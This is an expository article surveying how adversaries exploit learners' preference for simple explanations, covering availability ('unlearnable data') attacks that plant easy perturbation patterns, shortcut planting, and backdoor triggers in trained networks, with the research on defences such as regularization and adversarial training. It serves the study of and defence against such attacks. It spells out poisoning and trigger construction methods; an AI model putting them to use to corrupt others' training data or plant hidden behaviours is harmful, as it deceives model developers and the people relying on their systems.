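# Adversaries who exploit a learner's preference for simple explanations

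## How a preference for simple explanations works and where an adversary can use it

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the same facts. People follow it, statisticians build it into their formulas, and neural networks behave as if they followed it. People, statistical formulas and neural networks are all learners in that they form predictions from data. Each has to choose among hypotheses, which are candidate rules that explain the data seen so far and predict data not yet seen. Preferring short, simple hypotheses usually works well when nobody has arranged the data. But it can go badly wrong if an adversary knows which explanation a learner will prefer and chooses the data so that this explanation is false.

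The computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 as a typical IQ-test item in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006). Almost anyone will continue it with 25, the next square. But the rule "square n, then add (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)" gives the same first four terms, because the added product is zero for each of them. Its fifth term is 49, and whoever writes the sequence is free to continue it that way.

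An adversary can defeat any fixed, computable method of predicting sequences of zeros and ones, as *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) proves. The adversary works out the predictor's next guess and writes the other symbol. Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The adversary writes 1, the predictor guesses 1, the adversary writes 0, and so on. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a very simple sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The defeating sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its output. Randomising the guesses doesn't help much, because the adversary can write whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

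### Why a learner cannot do without a preference

Removing all preference among explanations, even for the sake of safety, leaves a learner unable to generalize from its data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a small example. A learner is trying to find a rule that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It has seen 4 go to 4, 8 go to 8 and 11 go to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and equally many of them give each of the 19 possible answers. A learner that weighs all these rules equally gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data.

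Most people would guess the rule "return the same number", which sends 0 to 0. The rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. The size of the family a rule comes from doesn't justify preferring the first, because although it is one of only 361 straight lines here, one can also construct a family of 361 cubic rules that contains the second. Experience doesn't justify the preference either, because a learner that relies on which rules worked in the past is again extrapolating from data, and the same counting argument applies to that extrapolation (results of this sort are called No Free Lunch theorems). Some preference therefore has to come from outside the data, and a learner worried about adversaries can only choose which preference to have and how strong to make it.

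### Measuring simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Hutter's example of a simple string is "the string of one million ones", which a very short program can print. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. No program can compute K for every string, so people use stand-ins, such as the size of a compressed file.

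A simplicity prior turns these lengths into starting probabilities. In the version introduced by Ray Solomonoff, a hypothesis of complexity K gets the weight 2^−K before any data arrive, so every extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit hypothesis starts at roughly one in a thousand, and a 30-bit hypothesis at roughly one in a billion. If both predict everything perfectly, the odds stay at about a million to one for the shorter one, however much data arrive. The longer one can catch up only if it gives the observed data about a million times the probability that the shorter one does. To keep the shorter hypothesis ahead, an adversary needs only to hide the data that it predicts worse than the longer one.

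Real data seldom fit a rule perfectly, and a learner then has to trade length against fit. The two-part description length puts both in the same currency. It adds the bits needed to state the hypothesis to the bits needed to state the data given that hypothesis:

description length = L(h) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x, h)

Here L(h) is the length of hypothesis h, and p(y | x, h) is the probability that h gives to the correct label y for input x. Encoding a label takes no bits if h gives it probability 1, and one bit if h gives it probability 1/2.

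Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this to a well-known case, photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the rule "water behind it means waterbird" take 20 bits and be right 95% of the time, and let a rule about the bird's own shape take 200 bits and be right 99% of the time. Each label then costs about 0.29 bits under the first rule and 0.08 under the second. With 100 photographs the background rule is far cheaper overall, at 49 bits against 208. The shape rule becomes the cheaper one at around 875 photographs. (A learner can also multiply L(h) by a bias strength λ, and a larger λ puts the switch off for longer.)

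Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch in this way. They used handwritten digits with an easy but unreliable colour cue in some runs and a reliable but complicated watermark in others. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is encouraging for the theory, though the features in these tests were much easier to separate than those in ordinary photographs. An adversary can prevent the switch by making the false cue correct in every training example. The cue then makes no errors for the longer rule to avoid, so the learner never switches, whether it has 875 such examples or 875 million.

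All of these lengths depend on the language used to state the hypotheses. Moving from one universal computer to another changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them. The constant hardly matters with enough data, but Hutter is willing to call 100 bits reasonable, "maybe even" 2^30, which is enormous compared with four numbers from an IQ test. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any set of starting probabilities counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can design a code that gives the shortest names to whatever one likes. They also point out that the text of *Hamlet* is long for a reader who has never come across it, but only three words long for one who knows it by heart. So an adversary has to plant a pattern that is short for the particular learner they are attacking, given what that learner already has.

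### The same preference in neural networks

Ordinary neural networks tend to learn simple functions that also work on new inputs, even though nobody writes a simplicity prior into them. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Training adjusts a network's parameters, which often far outnumber the training examples, until its outputs match the labels. A vast number of functions would match those labels, and most would be useless on new inputs.

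Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias toward simplicity using functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded the function it computed each time. They scored each function's complexity, K, by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K, as in Solomonoff's prior. Because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, the untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over levels of complexity. Choosing uniformly among the functions would instead give a complex one nearly every time.

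Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias in networks that use the tanh function as their response curve, by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained networks with and without the weakened bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The weakened networks did much worse when the target was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The weakened networks still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was too little to outweigh the number of complex functions. Tests on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), gave broadly similar results. The researchers could not significantly strengthen the bias, so their results don't show whether more of it would help.

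In the experiment, the networks with the ordinary, strong bias most often learned a function *simpler* than the target. The labels were honest, and these networks still did better than the others on simple targets. The tendency matters more when an adversary chooses the labels, because the adversary can then decide what the too-simple function will be.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared ordinary training with random sampling of parameters on small networks, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. Training generalised better when data were scarce, and its lead generally shrank as the data grew. How much of a network's generalisation comes from its architecture and how much from the training method therefore seems to depend on the amount of data, so Mingard's account is a better guide in some settings than in others.

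The usual strength of the simplicity bias is not best for every task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a search procedure to redesign the response curve inside the network for each of more than 20 data sets, none of which an adversary had altered. For classifying images, the search produced curves close to those already in common use. For spreadsheet-like tables, predicting numerical values and data with misleading shortcuts, it found curves that favoured more complex functions and performed better.

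### What the adversary controls, knows and wants

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which covers the adversary's abilities, knowledge and goals. The strongest adversary picks all the data. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) treats this as a game in which the adversary presents an item, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then announces the "true" label. The learner can succeed only because the announced labels must always agree with some function from a class fixed in advance. If the class is rich enough, this requirement no longer limits the adversary.

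More often the adversary controls a fraction of the training data, where it has added or altered some examples, or it arrives after training and can only tamper with the inputs. When it tampers with inputs, its knowledge of the model seems to matter. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) varied the strength of the bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Models with a weaker bias held up better against alterations computed from the model itself, while models with a stronger bias held up better against alterations taken from attacks on a different model. Legg's adversary also has to be able to run the predictor. Planting an easy false pattern in the training data requires less knowledge, perhaps only a fair guess at what the learner will find easy.

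Adversaries have different aims. An availability attack is meant to make a whole data set useless for learning the intended task. A backdoor attack is meant to add one hidden behaviour without changing ordinary performance. A fraudster wants the victim to make a particular decision, usually to hand over money.

The water behind the waterbirds is an accidental shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the label in training but not where the model will be used. Such accidents are common enough that *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion whenever a trivial solution turns up for a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades. An accidental shortcut usually has exceptions, such as a duck on a lawn, and a learner can find them. An adversary can leave out the exceptions and choose a pattern that suits the learner's preference for simplicity. In *Trapped by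 simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) deliberately did this to transformers, the network design behind most language models. They chose a task in which a wrong function scored about as well as the right one on strings of bits with random errors, then trained the transformers on such strings. The transformers' simplicity bias led them to the wrong function, and a test on more strings with the same kind of errors would barely have revealed the mistake.

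Three kinds of planted pattern recur in what follows.

First, an adversary can fake the record. A fraudster shows investors a long run of steady returns, and the simplest explanation is that the manager is skilled. But in a Ponzi scheme, the payouts come from later investors' deposits.

An adversary can plant a shortcut by adding a faint pattern to each training image, chosen to match the image's label. The network learns the pattern and ignores the objects, so it fails on clean images, which lack the pattern.

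An adversary can plant a trigger by adding a few training examples that always pair an unusual mark with a label the adversary chose. The trained network works normally until the mark appears, then gives the chosen label.

Should a learner that faces such an adversary weaken its preference for simplicity? Researchers and practice offer four answers:

- Weaken it, so that a false pattern cannot win merely by being easy.
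- Keep it or strengthen it, since a hidden extra rule makes a hypothesis longer.
- Leave it as it is and look for more evidence, above all evidence the adversary does not control.
- Change the training data, so that the planted pattern no longer predicts anything.

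## Planted shortcuts and the case for weakening the preference

An adversary can exploit a known, fixed preference for simplicity. Networks of different designs share the preference, so the adversary can often plant a pattern that is easier to learn than the true rule without knowing anything about the particular network. People who want to weaken the preference argue that a learner more open to complex rules would be harder to steer this way and would have some chance of finding the true rule even when an easier one fits.

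### How far a network follows the easiest feature

A classifier can tell most white swans from bears by colour, but it will then misclassify polar bears. Shape is a better guide but harder to learn. It is difficult to measure how much harder with photographs, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which they could measure the difference.

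Each example in their main data set is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. One number is a simple feature, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. The other 49 are complex features. The values of each fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 features is enough to predict the class perfectly.

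The researchers trained networks on these data and then scrambled some of the features in the test examples, so that those features were no longer related to the class. They measured the effect with a ranking score on which 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is guessing. Scrambling the one simple feature lowered the score from 1.00 to about 0.50, while scrambling all 49 complex features at once left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet the networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the researchers removed the simple feature.

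A version with pictures gave the same result. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. They scored between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digits scrambled, and still scored 1.00 with the photographs scrambled. One of the four can tell these cars from these trucks 95.4% of the time when it has only the photographs to learn from.

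A network offered two perfect features takes the easier one, which is perhaps not surprising. In a further experiment, networks still relied on the easy feature when it was less accurate. It predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) was still perfect. The networks got about 95% of the test examples right, and 50% once the researchers scrambled the easy feature. A search over training settings, such as the learning rate, didn't change this.

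A learner that minimised description length would almost certainly have done better. The easy feature was uninformative for about a tenth of the 40,000 training examples, and encoding those labels at one bit each takes about 4,000 bits. A seven-band rule should take far fewer, since it needs only a direction in a 50-dimensional space and six cut points. The networks instead memorised most of the exceptions (they got at least 98% of the *training* examples right) and kept the easy rule for everything else. This doesn't happen everywhere, since Marty and colleagues found networks that switched to a more complex rule roughly when description length predicted it. But a trained network's bias can evidently be stronger than Occam's razor would justify, and can do harm even without an adversary.

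Alternating bands are an odd feature, and they may be unusually hard to learn with gradient-based training, which improves a network by many small adjustments. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold widely. For a simplified case, a network with one hidden layer and a complex feature of three bands, they prove that training builds up the weights on the simple feature and hardly changes those on the complex one.

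The networks also remained highly confident even when several complex features contradicted the simple one, which makes the problem harder to notice from the outside.

### How an availability attack uses the preference

In an availability attack, the adversary plants a feature that people can't see, unlike the digit above the car. The adversary takes correctly labelled images and adds a small change, called a perturbation, to each one, leaving the labels as they are. The perturbation is commonly limited to 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each pixel's colour values. It depends on the image's label, so the perturbations on cat images share a feature that those on dog images lack.

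Somebody else now trains a network on these images. Two rules fit the labels, one based on what cats and dogs look like and one based on which perturbation is present. The second is much easier to learn and has no exceptions. Training adjusts a network in response to its errors, and as the network picks up the perturbations, its errors on the training images fall towards zero, so there is little left to push it towards learning about animals. The person training it sees excellent results until the network is given ordinary photographs. These carry no perturbation, and the network does little better than guessing.

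The adversary here often has a fair grievance. Researchers mostly propose these attacks to protect people whose pictures companies collect without asking, and they call the result unlearnable data. One company gathered more than three billion face images without asking. The learner faces the same problem whether or not the attack is justified.

By 2022, researchers were computing perturbations with several methods that seemed to have little in common. Some methods optimized the changes so that the trained network would perform as badly as possible on clean images. Others minimized the training errors, on the theory that a network with no errors has nothing to learn. A third group used the changes that cause the largest errors in an already trained network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, suspected that all of these methods worked for the same reason.

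They separated the perturbations from the images, gave each perturbation its image's label, and tested whether a linear model could learn to sort them. A linear model, which only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, is about as simple as a classifier gets. It sorted the perturbations of four attacks with 100% accuracy, and those of a variant of one of them with 91.5%. Researchers call perturbations linearly separable when a linear model can sort them perfectly. On the clean CIFAR-10 images, a linear model reached only 49.9%, even on the examples it had trained on.

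Successful attacks had this property, but they might have worked for another reason. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the property was enough by itself. They generated random patterns that were linearly separable by construction, without using any network or image, and added them faintly to the training images. A standard network, ResNet-18, classifies 94.69% of clean test images correctly after training on unaltered images. After training on the altered ones, it classified 13.54% correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Six earlier attacks had reduced its accuracy to between 6.25% and 56.65%. For a 100-class set of larger photographs, generating the random patterns took under three seconds, compared with more than seven hours for the earlier methods that the researchers timed.

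The second experiment matters more than the first to the case against a fixed preference, because the adversary didn't need to know which network it was attacking or have one of its own to practise on. It only needed to know that networks tend to rely on easy patterns. The same kind of random pattern worked on four different networks, and on the larger photographs it cut accuracy from around 80% to between 10.7% and 14.7%.

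The attack needs control of nearly all the relevant data. When Yu and colleagues poisoned half of the training images, the network reached about 93% accuracy on clean test images, roughly what it would have reached with the clean half alone. Even with 90% poisoned, it reached about 85%. The network learned little from the poisoned images but could still learn from the others. An adversary who controls every image in *one* class, however, can largely prevent the network from learning that class. With a single class poisoned, the network got 2.7% of that class right and 94.7% of the rest. In a dataset of 10,575 people's faces, poisoning the pictures of 50 people reduced accuracy on those 50 to 13.6%, while accuracy on everyone else was above 80%.

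### Patterns that are easy without being linear

Linear separability is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the sorting test on a larger collection of attacks and found an exception. Autoregressive perturbations, in which a formula determines each pixel's value from its neighbours, were harder for a linear model to sort than clean photographs, but they still ruined a network's training.

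| Training images | Linear model's accuracy on the perturbations | Network's test accuracy, ordinary training | Network's test accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% (on the images themselves) | 94.4% | 87.2% |
| Error-minimising | 100% | 24.6% | 85.6% |
| Error-maximising | 100% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
| Autoregressive | 39.6% | 13.8% | 84.1% |
| One altered pixel per image | about 100% | 15.4% | 11.8% |

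The exception weakens the shortcut explanation less than it may seem to, because the autoregressive perturbations are still easy for the kind of network that the attack targets. A small two-layer network that scans an image for local patterns can sort them without trouble, although they are hard for a linear model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable" does.

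They also found that networks can learn useful features from "unlearnable" data. They took networks trained on poisoned images and refitted only the last layer, using 5,000 clean images. For the error-maximising attack, accuracy rose to 70.0%. Refitting the last layer of a network with random, untrained parameters gave 36.0%, so the poisoned network had clearly learned something about the objects in the pictures but had not been using it. For six of the eleven poisoned data sets, the refitted network beat the untrained one by more than ten points. For one version of the error-minimising attack, it did slightly worse than the untrained one.

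The last column of the table shows results for adversarial training, in which the training procedure alters each image, within a small limit, to cause as much error as it can. A planted pattern no stronger than these alterations stops being a reliable guide, so the network has to use other features. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data by about seven points and recovers most of the accuracy lost to the first three attacks. It fails against an attack that changes one pixel by a large amount, because alterations of 8 steps are too small to hide that change. It also didn't help the networks of Shah and colleagues, which still used none of the complex features. Adversarial training seems to work against faint shortcuts but to be of little use against shortcuts that are easy to learn without being faint.

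### Attacks and countermeasures in 2026

Neither attackers nor defenders have won since. Researchers have extended the attacks from image classifiers to image generators and models that outline objects, and they keep finding new ways to build such attacks. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) presents an attack that needs only linear classifiers to construct its perturbations, which fits the view that these attacks succeed mainly because of the victim model's own preference for simple explanations.

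Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, doubt that linear shortcuts fully explain the attack. They point out that a linear model trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still classifies more than 30% of clean test images correctly, while deep networks can fall to about 10%. If the attack worked only by offering a linear shortcut, the linear model should be the most vulnerable.

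Their own explanation concerns the features a network computes from an image before it gives an answer. They estimated the mutual information between the features of a poisoned image and those of its clean version, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Attacks that lowered it more tended to do more damage (rank correlation 0.78). Deeper networks lost more mutual information and more accuracy, because small changes can grow from layer to layer. An attack designed to directly lower mutual information reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 9.95%.

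This complicates the case for weakening the preference. A linear model has about the strongest preference for simplicity possible, since it can represent only simple rules, and it lost the least. It also had the least to lose, because it never does well on these photographs. Even so, the comparison suggests that the ability to represent complex rules doesn't protect a learner by itself, since ResNet-18 had that ability and still relied on the planted pattern.

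Prior knowledge can also protect a learner. People who train an image network commonly start from one that has already learned from a large collection of other photographs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested existing attacks on such pretrained networks. Their pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean data and 61.82% with error-minimising perturbations. Another attack lowered accuracy only to 82.72%, though a third cut it to 23.17%. As the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the resistance gradually disappeared. A network that has already learned what cats look like needs only a short addition to connect that knowledge with the label "cat", so the planted pattern loses much of its advantage, even if the network's preference for simplicity is as strong as before.

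Li and colleagues then built an attack for this situation. It simulates how a pretrained network would learn in order to select perturbations that push an image towards a *wrong* class, whatever the image shows. This reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. For the simulation, the adversary needs a pretrained network to stand in for the victim's, not just a supply of random patterns.

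*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes detecting poisoned data by fitting a linear network to it. Such a network reaches only 46.53% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, so a much better fit suggests poisoning. The test would probably miss the autoregressive attack, however, since Zhu and colleagues found that images poisoned this way are about as hard for a linear model to fit as clean ones. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026) is among the latest attempts to train successfully on poisoned data.

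Sandoval-Segura and colleagues observe that the learner has an advantage because it acts after the poisoner. Someone who publishes poisoned photographs can't revise them afterwards, so the perturbations have to withstand every countermeasure invented later. That is a serious weakness in a scheme for protecting privacy, but future countermeasures don't help someone who has to train a network this week.

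### Two ways to favour more complex rules

Shah and colleagues tried training several networks and taking a vote among their predictions. This failed because independently trained networks have the same preference for simplicity, so they all rely on the same easy feature and mostly make the same predictions.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) describes a way to make the networks differ. The method trains a set of similar networks together on the same data, and each has to fit the labels. A network's input gradient lists how much its answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, which shows what the network is relying on. The method adds a penalty whenever two networks have similar input gradients. Once one network uses the easiest pattern, the penalty discourages the others from using it too, and some of them learn more complex patterns that also fit the labels.

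The method found such patterns in collages of images from different data sets, where every tile predicts the label and an ordinary network relies only on the easiest tile. The gains on real photographs were smaller. Collages are also a favourable test, because the competing features occupy different parts of the picture. An availability attack spreads its pattern over the same pixels as the object, so a penalty on similar gradients may have more difficulty separating the two.

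The other remedy changes what a single network learns easily. Each unit in a network passes its input through a response curve, or activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues replaced it with a curve made of about 50 adjustable points, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network with the curve held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the curve so that networks trained with it do better on data they haven't seen. Anyone can then use the resulting curve in ordinary training.

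The benefit depended heavily on the task:

- On 16 collections of spreadsheet-like data, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, a much older method. New curves closed the gap, and a variant with a separate curve for each column sometimes beat the trees. Even here some tables favoured simple functions.
- When the task was to predict a digit's numerical value instead of choosing among ten labels, accuracy on photographs of house numbers rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.
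- On addition with remainders, networks learned about ten times faster. A single curve trained on 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.
- On ordinary image classification, the gain was close to nothing. When the search started from scratch, it found quite unfamiliar curves that worked about as well as the usual ones.

The experiment closest to an attack used ten classes of collages, each combining a digit and a photograph that both predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With a new curve, the network shifted towards the photograph, though not as far as a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with long enough training it still came to rely mainly on the digit.

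None of these data sets came from an adversary, and the lack of any real gain on images is a problem because most of the evidence on availability attacks comes from images. The usual preference for simplicity seems about right for photographs nobody has tampered with. Someone who weakens it as a precaution can't expect better accuracy on those, and has little evidence beyond the collages that it would help when an adversary has tampered with the data.

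### Which complex rule?

The main objection is that weakening the preference doesn't help the learner identify which complex rule is right. In the invented waterbird example from earlier, the rule about the background takes 20 bits and the rule about the bird takes 200. Suppose an adversary has removed every exception, so that both rules fit all the training data. At a bias strength (λ) of 1, the learner favors the false rule by a factor of 2^180. Halving λ reduces this to 2^90, or about 10^27, which makes no practical difference. The two rules get equal weight only when λ is zero, but then the learner has no preference for simplicity and must give the same weight to every rule that fits.

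Most of those other rules are false as well. "Follow the background, except when there are exactly three clouds" fits perfectly if no training picture has three clouds, and one can invent endless exceptions like this. Weakening the preference lets in the true rule along with a huge number of elaborate versions of the false one. Mingard's networks with a weakened bias had a similar problem with simple targets, even on data that no one had tampered with.

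Weakening the preference for simplicity helps if a careless adversary leaves exceptions to the shortcut in the data. In the original waterbird example, halving λ would make the learner switch to the better rule after about 440 photographs instead of about 875. It might also have helped the networks that relied on a 95% accurate feature when perfectly accurate ones were available. But an adversary who controls the whole data set has no reason to leave exceptions in.

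A single measure of complexity also misses differences that affect accuracy. On the house numbers, Teney and colleagues found networks with different response curves that were equally complex by their measure but differed in accuracy. A follow-up, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), redesigned the response curves of small transformers. The new designs learned tasks such as four-digit addition two to three times faster, but many did worse than a standard transformer when moved to a different task of the same general kind. On children's stories, the improvement in predicting the next piece of text was mostly under one percentage point. The large gains came from a bias that suited one task, and a learner facing an adversary doesn't know in advance which bias it needs.

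The proponents largely accept this. According to *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, doing well on data unlike the training data always takes information from somewhere else. They reply that this information can come after training. Ordinary training produces one network, which uses the shortcut, and checking it afterwards won't change it. Training a varied set of networks may produce one that uses the real features, and choosing among them takes much less information than learning from scratch. Singling out one of 64 networks takes six bits. A hundred or so trustworthy images might be enough for that, though they would be far too few to train on.

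The search for new response curves relied on outside information in the same way. It found the curve that turned networks towards the photographs by scoring candidates on collages in which only the photograph was informative, so somebody had already decided that the photograph was what mattered. An adversary who also supplies the images used to choose the final network can leave the shortcut in them, and the network that uses the shortcut will look like the best of the set. An adversary who learns what has replaced the preference for simplicity can also plant a pattern to suit the replacement. A varied set of networks reduces the amount of clean data the learner needs, but the learner still needs some.

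## Backdoors and the case for keeping or strengthening the preference

An availability attack gives the learner an easier rule than the true one, and the learner adopts it. In a backdoor attack, the learner must still get ordinary inputs right so that nobody notices a problem. It therefore learns the correct rule plus an exception, which together take more bits to state than the correct rule alone. People who want to keep or strengthen the preference for simplicity argue that a learner that resists extra rules will also resist this exception.

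*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. An adversary adds spam containing a small mark, such as an unusual character, to the training data and labels it "not spam". The trained filter then lets through any spam with the mark.

Resisting every exception would have two practical advantages. First, it doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like, or having the trustworthy data that someone who weakens the preference needs to pick out the right complex rule. Second, poisoned examples that the learner fails to fit remain as training errors, which somebody may notice.

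### When a backdoor is possible

Manoj and Blum studied which learning problems are vulnerable to this attack. The answer depends on what they call memorization capacity. This is a precise version of spare capacity, the ability to fit extra, irrelevant rules on top of the correct one.

The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate groups of inputs that a learner could label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. For every way of assigning one of the two labels to each group, the class of hypotheses available to the learner must contain one that gives the groups those labels and still agrees with the true rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The capacity therefore depends on the true rule, the class, and the distribution of ordinary inputs. It is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is.

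For a backdoor, the relevant groups are those a trigger can produce, such as all spam with the mark added. Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity for such groups is at least one, the adversary can choose a trigger such that, with enough poisoned examples, a learner that fits its training data perfectly will almost certainly learn the backdoor. They also prove that no such attack can succeed if the capacity is zero, because no hypothesis in the class fits both the clean and the poisoned examples.

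Suppose a small spam filter receives two numbers for each message, a score for the wording and a count of some rare symbol. Spam scores between 1 and 10, honest mail scores between −1 and −10, and ordinary messages never contain the symbol. The filter multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and calls the message spam if the total is positive. Weights of 1 and 0 give the correct rule. Weights of 1 and −11 give the same answer on every ordinary message, because the count is zero, but adding one symbol to the highest-scoring spam lowers its total from 10 to −1, so the filter lets it through. The second weight can change how the filter labels spam containing the symbol without changing any other label, and the adversary uses this spare capacity for a backdoor.

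A smaller filter without the symbol count cannot distinguish marked spam from unmarked spam, so no weight can fit both the honest labels and the false ones. The capacity is therefore zero, and the poisoned examples can only cause errors.

Spare capacity depends on the data as well as the model. If ordinary mail contained the symbol in all amounts, with correct labels, any weight on the symbol would cause mistakes on that mail, so the larger filter would have no spare capacity. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear rules, but they also show that more flexible classes can have spare capacity even when ordinary data cover every possible input. Images and text fall far short of covering every possible input. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works as a trigger for a linear classifier, so the adversary doesn't need to know what ordinary data look like.

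These theorems concern a learner that accepts any hypothesis that fits the data. A learner with a strong preference for simplicity may reject some of those hypotheses, and Manoj and Blum give an example in which this helps. They limit the overall size of a linear classifier's weights and assume that the trigger moves an input no further than the gap between each class and the decision boundary. With enough poison in the data, no permitted weights fit all the examples with the required margin, so the attack shows up as training error. In the spam example, such a limit would rule out the weight of −11, even though the filter still receives both numbers. But an adversary who can put 22 symbols in a message needs a weight of only −0.5, which is much harder to rule out.

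### How regularization slows the learning of a trigger

Practitioners call a penalty on complexity during training regularization. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how much it slows the learning of a backdoor. Their classifiers minimized a total of three terms:

total = loss on clean data + β · loss on poisoned data + λ · penalty on the weights

Here λ is the bias strength, and β sets how much the poisoned examples count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as clean ones). The researchers raised β gradually and recorded the loss on test inputs carrying the trigger. A steep fall in this loss as β rises means the classifier learns the backdoor quickly. On a toy data set with two input dimensions, a classifier with λ = 10 learned the backdoor only when β was close to 1. With λ = 1, it learned the backdoor while β was still small.

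The pattern held for pairs of image classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair. Stronger penalties and smoother decision boundaries generally made classifiers learn the trigger more slowly. With a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the trigger mostly failed. Fewer settings did so when the researchers doubled the trigger's width or made it more visible.

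Cinà and colleagues also found direct signs that a backdoor is an addition to the correct rule. The weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor, and on handwritten digits the new large weights were in the corner where the trigger was. The researchers then identified the seven training images that had most influenced a given prediction. Many of these images contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simple.

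For neural networks, the researchers varied network size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) instead of λ. They treated both as measures of complexity.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Trigger success, 5% poison | Trigger success, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 94.4% |
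| ResNet-50 (larger) | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 95.1% |

With 5% poison, the smaller network with brief training was about half as vulnerable as the larger one with long training, but its clean accuracy was three points lower. With 15% poison, most of this advantage disappeared. Cinà and colleagues also converted the initial steepness of each curve to a scale on which 0 means the classifier doesn't learn the trigger and 1 means it learns the trigger as fast as possible. By their finest estimate, every network scored above 0.99. So simplicity seems to make the adversary need more poison without preventing the attack, and the evidence is better for older classifiers than for networks.

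### How much a trigger has to stand out

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a backdoor attack on a very small model. The adversary takes a fraction π of the examples in one class, moves each a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. A small π makes the poisoned examples hard to find, and a small α makes the trigger hard to see. The paper calculates exactly how large α must be for the attack to work at a given π.

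The first model is linear and represents all models with fixed features, which are quantities computed from the input in a way that training doesn't change. The poisoned examples tilt this model towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α in that direction, so the tilt pushes it towards the wrong class by an amount proportional to πα². The attack's success rate stays constant if πα² does, so α has to grow as π^−1/2 when π shrinks.

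The second model can also learn a feature and use its square. Seddik and Seddik assume that training has aligned this feature with the trigger. The squared feature gets a weight proportional to πα², and its value on a triggered input is roughly α². The push is therefore proportional to πα⁴, so as π shrinks, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4).

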